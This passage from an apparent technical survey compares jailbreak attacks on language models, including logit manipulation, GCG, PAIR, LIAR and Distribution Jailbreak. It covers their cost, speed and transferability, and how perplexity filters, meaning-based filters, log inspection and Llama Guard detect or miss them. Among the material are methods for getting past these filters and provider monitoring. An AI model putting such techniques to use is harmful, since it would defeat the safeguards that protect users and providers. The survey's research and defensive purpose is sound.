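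Logit manipulation attacks don't produce text that others can paste, so someone has to run the procedure against the target for every answer. JULI's network is much less effective even on another model in the same family. The pair of small models used in weak-to-strong jailbreaking is more reusable, since Zhao and colleagues steered both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 with the same pair. Grammar attacks are again the exception, because an ordinary Python grammar raised the success rate on all ten models that researchers tested.

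### How easily a provider can notice an attack

A filter for strange prompts usually measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens q₁ to qₙ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(qᵢ | text before qᵢ) ).

Perplexity is 2 if each token has a probability of one half, and 30,000 if each has a probability of one in 30,000. One of the GCG strings that Li and Liu examined had a perplexity of 29,885. They built a filter that rejected prompts with a perplexity above 1,000 and tested it on 13 models. The success rate of an attack with eight GCG strings fell from 64.7% to 1.0%.

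A perplexity filter wouldn't stop most logit manipulation, because the prompt is an ordinary question. But the question usually states the harmful request in plain words, so a filter that checks meaning, such as LADE, can catch it more easily. PAIR's prompts also read naturally, but they obscure their purpose, which makes them harder to catch by meaning. FlipAttack reverses text, which should give it a high perplexity, so a perplexity filter may catch it even if its meaning is hidden.

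The concealed variant of the Constrained Decoding Attack can avoid both kinds of filter, but a filter based on meaning could still catch CodeSpear because its prompt is an open request for malicious code.

Stealth matters little for weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment. The access they require largely confines them to open-weight models that the attacker runs, where there is no provider to hide from. Stealth matters more for JULI, BLINDBIAS and grammar attacks, which also work through hosted services.

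Judging from how they work, JULI and BLINDBIAS should leave a recognizable pattern in a provider's logs. JULI's calls would repeat the same request with an answer that grows by one token each time, and BLINDBIAS would also send identical calls dozens of times wherever it estimates probabilities. A provider could look for these sequences without reading the content. Some ordinary software may produce similar logs, for instance when resuming interrupted answers, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove an attack. A grammar attack needs only one call, so it leaves no such sequence.

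A filter on the answer doesn't depend on how the attacker phrased the request. When Li and Liu had Llama Guard 3 check the answers, it blocked 52% to 56% of them, whether the prompts contained random strings, GCG strings or natural-sounding phrases. The same should hold for text obtained through logit manipulation, as long as the filter reads the whole answer, including the part the user sent back.

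### Time on the attacker's own hardware

Wang, Hu and Wagner timed six attacks on Llama 3 8B with two NVIDIA A5000 graphics processors. The times are averages, presumably per answer. The table also gives the Harmful Info Scores from their AdvBench tests, where the model scored 0.39 without an attack.

| Attack | Seconds | Trained parameters | Harmful Info Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 937 | 0 | 0.35 |
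| LINT | 99.7 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Emulated disalignment | 2.32 | 0 | 3.02 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1.39 | 0 | 1.26 |
| JULI | 0.71 | about 10 million | 3.44 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.70 | about 10 billion | – |

JULI was about 1,300 times faster than GCG and 140 times faster than LINT. However, GCG's time includes the search for a string, while JULI's leaves out the training of its network. A fairer measure of total time for m requests is

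T(m) = preparation + m × time per request.

GCG can take much less time per request if the attacker prepares one string to use on many requests. Li and Liu put the search for such a universal string at about 5.2 hours on one NVIDIA A100, a faster processor. That is about as long as 20 separate searches of 937 seconds. It averages 36 seconds per request over the 520 AdvBench requests, and less than 0.2 seconds over 100,000 requests. This saves time only if the string works, and it didn't on Llama 3 8B, where GCG's answers were no more informative than those of the unattacked model.

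LINT has to compare candidate sentences again for every request. It needs no training, so it would suit an attacker who wants only a few answers, but 10,000 requests would take more than 11 days at the measured speed, compared with about two hours for JULI after training.

The zero for weak-to-strong jailbreaking assumes that a small unsafe model already exists, but Zhao and colleagues had to train theirs. They estimated that the attack takes 20% more computation, but Wang, Hu and Wagner found that it took twice as long as a directly fine-tuned model. The two small models had only about a billion parameters each, so the extra time may come from running three models in turn at every token.

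Once an attacker has fine-tuned the target, it runs at normal speed and needs no special decoder. JULI, at 0.71 seconds, is no faster, but it trains roughly a thousandth as many parameters as fine-tuning does. This saving may not matter much for a small model, since Qi and colleagues needed only six updates to remove most of Llama 2 7B's refusals. Logit manipulation has a clearer advantage when the target is too large for the attacker to train, or when a provider returns log probabilities but doesn't allow fine-tuning.

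### Calls to a hosted model

On a hosted model, the attacker pays for calls and for the text in them. JULI sends the request and the answer so far with every call. For a request of r tokens and an answer of n tokens, the total input is

n · r + n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

An 80-token answer to a 20-token request takes 80 calls and 4,760 input tokens, compared with one call and 20 input tokens for an ordinary question. An answer ten times as long takes 335,600 input tokens, about 70 times as many. Training adds more calls because JULI collects log probabilities at every position of 100 example answers. If the answers averaged 100 tokens, that would be 10,000 calls before the first attack.

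PAIR looks much cheaper by its published figures, but these leave out failures. Chao and colleagues report the average number of calls for the requests on which PAIR succeeded. A failed request uses all 90 calls. If s is the success rate and q the published average, the number of calls per success is

[ s · q + (1 − s) · 90 ] / s.

| Target | Success rate | Published calls per success | Calls per success, with failures |
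|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56 | about 2,200 |

PAIR needed few queries on models that were easy to jailbreak and many more on Llama 2. The same paper lists 256,000 queries per success for GCG, but the attacker runs those on a local copy of the model, so they are not comparable with calls that a provider charges for and can record.

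BLINDBIAS makes 283 calls per answer on Gemini 3.5 Flash, over three times PAIR's maximum. Its average harmfulness grade there was 3.58, compared with 1.36 for PAIR and 1.44 for FlipAttack. On GLM-5, BLINDBIAS's grade was 4.29 and FlipAttack's was 4.11 with only one call, so an attacker would have little reason to pay for hundreds. Text-only logit manipulation is worth its cost mainly on models that have learned to resist disguised prompts.

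Grammar attacks are probably the easiest logit manipulation attacks to scale on hosted models because they need only a single call, although the attacker may have to construct a new format for each request.

### Using probabilities to find a better prompt

Some prompt-based attacks use a model's probabilities to guide their search but don't change how it decodes. They address a weakness of PAIR, which gets little useful feedback when the target answers every version of a prompt with the same refusal. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Away from Refusal* that refusals have a very consistent pattern of probabilities at the first token. Their attack, Distribution Jailbreak, chooses a prompt template and then adjusts an added string to maximize the KL divergence of the model's first-token probabilities from that pattern.

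Suppose a model refuses two prompts. For the first, "I", "Sure" and "The" have their usual probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. For the second, they have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The replies may be identical, but the second set of probabilities has a KL divergence of about 0.10 from the usual one, so the attacker can see which prompt to develop further. A higher divergence doesn't necessarily mean the model is closer to giving a useful answer, because a prompt that made it change the subject would also raise the divergence.

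Fu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on every open-weight model they tested and above 94% on GPT-4.1, a hosted OpenAI model from 2025. The attack needs some log probabilities but no prefill, so a provider that blocks only prefills would still be vulnerable. The attack can't run on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log probabilities. LADE uses much the same regularity for defence.

Li and Liu use the logit gap between refusal and agreement as a guide. They look for a phrase whose tokens together close the gap:

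F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ ≥ Δ₀,

where Fᵢ is the amount by which the i-th added token lowers the gap and Δ₀ is the gap at the start. In the three-token example, where Δ₀ is 3, three added tokens that lowered the gap by 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 would leave "Sure" 0.2 ahead of "I". A logit bias of 3.2 on "Sure" would have the same effect on these two tokens, but the phrase achieves it through the prompt alone.

The search considers only tokens that are plausible under the model, so most of the resulting phrases read like ordinary text, with a median perplexity of 23. With eight phrases per request, the perplexity filter that stopped GCG lowered the success rate only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Finding eight phrases took about two minutes on one A100. This required 125 times fewer model runs than the original form of GCG, but only 17 times fewer than a faster version that produces a comparable set of strings.

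Much of the advantage comes from variety. With an affirmative phrase added and one attempt per request, these phrases, GCG strings and random strings all succeeded about 31% of the time. The eight phrases did better as a set because they tended to fail on different requests. On Qwen 2.5 72B, they succeeded on 37.9% of requests, compared with less than 5% for eight GCG strings or eight random strings.

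The search needs the full list of scores. When Li and Liu restricted it to the top 20, its first choice of token matched that of the unrestricted search on at most 18% of prompts. An attacker can instead search on a small open-weight model and send the resulting phrases to a larger one. This worked within model families but hardly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the success rate was 5.4% with the phrases and 4.0% with an affirmative phrase alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

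Developers can also train against such phrases. After Li and Liu trained a 7B Qwen model to resist four of them, four other phrases succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and a new search found no phrases that worked. The same training failed on a 0.5B model, where a new search raised the success rate back to 56.2%. These results suggest that larger models may learn to resist this kind of prompt in general, though one training setup is limited evidence.

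LIAR resembles these attacks in theory but reads only text. It appeared in its final form in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The ideal source of attack prompts would write a continuation q of the request with probability

ρ*(q) ∝ ρ₀(q) · exp( R(q)/β ),

where ρ₀ is an ordinary language model, R rewards continuations that lead to a harmful answer, and β controls how closely the source stays to ordinary text. This is the same form as the alignment formula that emulated disalignment reverses. In practice, LIAR has GPT-2 write many continuations, sends each to the target and checks whether any answer avoids refusal phrases.

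In the final version of their paper, Beetham and colleagues claim that LIAR is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier attacks that add strings to the prompt. In the 2024 version, LIAR wrote 100 prompts in 45 seconds, whereas GCG took 16 minutes to write one. They add that LIAR can produce over 10,000 prompts before GCG finishes its first, but this comparison counts only the time to write the prompts. They measured 0.19 seconds per short answer on Vicuna 7B. At that rate, the target would need about 32 minutes to reply to 10,000 prompts, twice as long as GCG's search. On a hosted model, each prompt would also require a call that the provider can see.

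More attempts don't always help, either. On Vicuna 7B, LIAR succeeded on 12.6% of requests at the first try and 97.1% within 100 tries. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 0.65% and 3.85%. If those tries had been independent, 100 of them would have succeeded on about 48% of requests, so for most requests, nearly every continuation that GPT-2 wrote must have failed. GCG, which uses the model's weights, succeeded on 23.7% of requests on Llama 2 7B.
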